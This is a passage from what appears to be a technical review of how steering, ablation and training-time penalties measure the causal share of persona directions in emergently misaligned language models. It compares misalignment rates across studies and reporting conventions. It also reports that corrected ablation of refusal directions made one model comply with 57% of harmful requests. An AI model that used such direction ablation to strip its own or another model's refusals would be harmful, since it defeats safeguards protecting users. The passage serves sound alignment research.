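| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0% |
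| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 71% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 164% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 19% |

Random vectors of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any strength up to 0.30, so the steering results are good evidence that the direction can cause misalignment. But the last column cannot be a causal share, because it runs from 0% to 164% for the same direction, model and questions, depending only on α. The researcher chooses how much of the direction to add when steering, whereas ablation removes whatever amount the fine-tuned model has.

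A more informative test would first measure how far fine-tuning moved the activations along v, then add the same shift to the original model. If that shift were equivalent to α = 0.2, for instance, the relevant rate would be 5.6%. Even this test would measure only what the shift does by itself. Fine-tuning may also have made the model more sensitive to the direction, or changed something else that the direction's effect depends on.

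Nadaf removed all four dimensions at each layer but added only one of them, so the removal and addition results might not describe the same part of the subspace.

### The coherence limit sets the strength

The limit on incoherent answers partly determines the reported effect of steering. In Nadaf's data, the 10% limit that Wang and colleagues used would allow α = 0.30 and give a rate of 45.4%. A 1% limit would allow at most α = 0.25 and give a rate of 19.8%. Nadaf fixed the range of strengths before the experiment, which prevents a search for the most impressive result but does not make the cut-off less arbitrary.

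At α = 0.50, the misaligned share depends almost entirely on whether incoherent answers are counted. Only about 33 of the 700 answers were coherent, and 87% of those were misaligned. Among all 700, the share was 5.4%. The fall from 45.4% is therefore a sign that the text became incoherent, not that the model's behaviour improved.

A coherence limit can also favour some directions over others. If one SAE latent starts to garble text at half the strength of another, researchers will test it at half the strength, and it may rank lower even if it produces more misalignment per unit of steering. This ranking is sensible for choosing a latent to control a model with, but less suitable for deciding which latent caused the misalignment, because fine-tuning may have strengthened the first latent by too little to garble the text.

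### Penalising latents during training

A softer form of removal leaves the persona latents in place but penalizes the model for strengthening them during fine-tuning. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) applied this penalty to 20 latents of an SAE at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They selected the latents much as Wang and colleagues had, by steering in both directions and allowing at most 10% incoherent answers.

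For each latent that fine-tuning normally strengthens, the penalty at a token is

λ × max(0, zᵢ(fine-tuned) − zᵢ(original))²

where zᵢ is the latent's activity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the activity is 0.2 in the original model and 0.5 in the fine-tune, the squared term is 0.3² = 0.09. If it falls to 0.1, there is no penalty. For latents that fine-tuning normally weakens, the formula penalises a fall instead. Unlike ablation, this leaves the original amount of each latent in place, and it can protect the helpful-assistant latents that ablation would damage.

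After ordinary training on incorrect financial advice, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. A penalty of λ = 1,000 lowered the misaligned share to 21%. A penalty of λ = 100,000 lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. The same 20 latents therefore appear to account for 48% or 93% of the misalignment, depending on the strength of the penalty.

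Part of the incoherence came from later layers adapting to the penalty. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers after layer 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence was near its usual level.

They then used the 20 latents found with financial advice to constrain training in other fields. A penalty of λ = 13,000 lowered misalignment by an average of 93% over six fields, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and the trained bad behaviour fell by 4% in relative terms. Penalising random latents, or latents picked only because their activity changed most, reduced misalignment partially or not at all. The model kept giving bad advice in the field it was trained on while broad misalignment largely disappeared, which is a control that Nadaf's projection lacked.

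But these results come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that freezing the layers after layer 20 did not prevent the return, so changes to those layers were not necessary for it. Replacing the layer-20 activation of every generated token with the original model's activation eliminated the misalignment, which places the cause at or before that layer. A new search at layer 20 found other latents that could steer the behaviour, and penalising these along with the first set kept the rate of misalignment lower.

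With further training, the model most likely learned to use directions that the penalty did not cover. A reduction during training is therefore limited evidence about what causes the behaviour. If the model can produce the same behaviour through other latents, the original 20 may have been the easiest to use but not necessary. The share attributed to the same 20 latents would be 93% after one pass and lower after several.

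In Nadaf's model, misalignment did not return in a second pass under the full projection. The projection and penalty experiments used different models, layers and directions, so this result does not establish that projection is more durable than a penalty. Nadaf's model also lost the trained bad behaviour, whereas the penalised model kept it.

### Steering away during training can backfire

Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing a model away from a persona direction during training can make it more misaligned. They fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice and subtracted a multiple of its persona direction from the activations throughout. The misalignment rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. Nadaf reports a rise from 24% to 51% based on a single run, but the two later runs gave very similar results.

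The effect was specific to the persona direction. Subtracting random vectors of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, at or below the ordinary rate for each run. In the first run, a weaker push away from the persona gave 37.8%, so the increase grew with the strength of the push.

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training compensates for the steering. In a hypothetical example, the model fits the bad advice best when its activation extends 3 units along the direction. If steering subtracts 4 units during training, the weights have to produce 7 to reach 3. Once the steering stops, the activation extends 7 units instead of 3.

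Projection sets the component to zero however much of it the weights produce, so training them to produce more cannot improve the fit. In these studies, projection lowered misalignment, while subtraction roughly doubled it.

The result comes from only one small model and one kind of bad advice, and Drake and Eberstadt expect the outcome to depend on how the fine-tune uses the persona. Even so, it rules out using the sign of a training-time steering effect as a simple test of whether a direction causes misalignment.

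### What replaces the removed component

Ablation removes everything along v, including what the original model already had there. Researchers could instead reset the component to the original average, c:

h′ = h − (h·v − c)v

Suppose the component averages 4 in the original model and 6 after fine-tuning. Removing only what fine-tuning added leaves 4, while ordinary ablation removes the original 4 as well. If misalignment fell further under ordinary ablation, some of the measured share would have come from removing that original 4.

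Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, show how much the reference point can matter for refusal. They ablated refusal directions after the last layer of eight models, where activations cluster far from zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average cosine between the activation and the direction was 0.32 for harmful requests and −0.28 for ordinary ones, so ablation altered both. They then removed from the direction the part it shared with the average activation for ordinary requests, which brought the average cosine for those requests to 0. With the corrected ablation, the model complied with 57% of harmful requests instead of 10%, and 26% of its ordinary answers changed instead of 44%.

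In Gemma-2-9B, ordinary ablation made half of the answers collapse into repetition, and correcting the direction reduced this to 1%. Shifting the reference point with a formula like the one above is another possible correction, but the two are not equivalent. When the direction overlapped heavily with the average activation, the share of ordinary answers that changed was 39 to 46 percentage points higher with the shifted reference point than with the corrected direction.

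These figures are for refusal at the last layer, so they cannot be applied to emergent misalignment in the middle layers. The same problem can arise there, however, because the average component along a persona direction may also be nonzero. Reports of a causal share should therefore include the value that replaced the removed component, and preferably the share measured with a second replacement value.

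### Which tokens the intervention covers

Evidence about token positions comes from tests of single SAE latents. Researchers often switch a latent off at one token and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. They usually pick the token where the latent is most active, but which token that is depends on the SAE.

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs from the same starting point, changing one training choice in each, so a given latent should have a similar meaning in all of them. In Gemma-2-2B, the selected token was the same in two of the SAEs for only 13.9% of latents. This is about four times the chance rate, but most comparisons between SAEs therefore also compared different tokens.

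Noël then estimated how much of the variation in measured effects came from SAEs giving different results for particular latents. This share was 7.6% in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B when tokens were selected separately for each SAE. It fell to 0.0% and 2.4% when all the SAEs used the same tokens. More text made the problem worse because there were more places to select from.

Noël found that two conventions besides the position convention could each reverse the result of a comparison on identical data: whether to leave out special tokens, and whether to divide the effect by the size of the intervention.

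Studies of emergent misalignment usually intervene on many tokens and grade whole answers, so researchers don't have to choose a single token. They still have to choose whether to intervene on the prompt, the answer or both. Nadaf steered at every token, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied their penalty only to the tokens of the training answers. A persona that forms while the model processes the question might survive an ablation that starts with the answer, because the model can still use stored results from the prompt when it processes later tokens.

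### How the answers are counted

The same answers can give quite different rates, depending on which are included and how they are averaged. Nadaf scored the answers from the steering experiment in two ways. The first left out answers close to the topic of the training data, and averaged the results within each cluster of related questions before averaging across clusters. This gave rates of 45.4% at α = 0.30 and 19.8% at α = 0.25. The second averaged over all individual answers, which gave 58.3% and 32.3%.

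Judges can also disagree about damaged text. Dang and Ngo found that two standard safety judges scored collapsed answers in opposite directions, which was enough to create an apparent effect of 46 percentage points. A coherence filter should remove most such answers, but an intervention that often damages text leaves fewer answers to grade, and the remaining ones may come from the easier questions.

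### What usually differs between SAE and mean-difference studies

Studies of the two kinds of direction seldom make these choices in the same way.

| Choice | SAE latents | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Usually the one layer where researchers trained the SAE | One layer, a band of layers or every layer |
| Number of directions | Often 10 to 20 latents together | Usually one |
| Amount removed | The latent's own contribution | Everything along the direction |
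| Selection | Often by steering effect, under a coherence limit | By subtracting averages, sometimes after trying several layers |

Switching off a latent and ablating its direction could give different shares, even with an identical direction, because they can remove different amounts. Suppose a latent has an activity of 1.5 and the activation extends 4 units along its decoder vector. Switching the latent off subtracts 1.5 and leaves 2.5, which comes from other latents and the SAE's constant vector. Directional ablation subtracts all 4 units.

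Studies often differ in the type of intervention as well. Wang and colleagues steered against their latents at an adjustable strength, Arditi and Chen switched theirs off, and Drake and Eberstadt projected a direction out.

Suppose removing ten latents at one layer gave a share of 60%, and removing a mean difference at every layer gave 90%. The mean difference might be the better direction, but the higher share might also come from removing it at more layers. Changing only the layers moved Soligo and colleagues' share from 76% to 99%. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to project out both sets of directions at the same layer and over the same tokens, with the same replacement value and number of dimensions.
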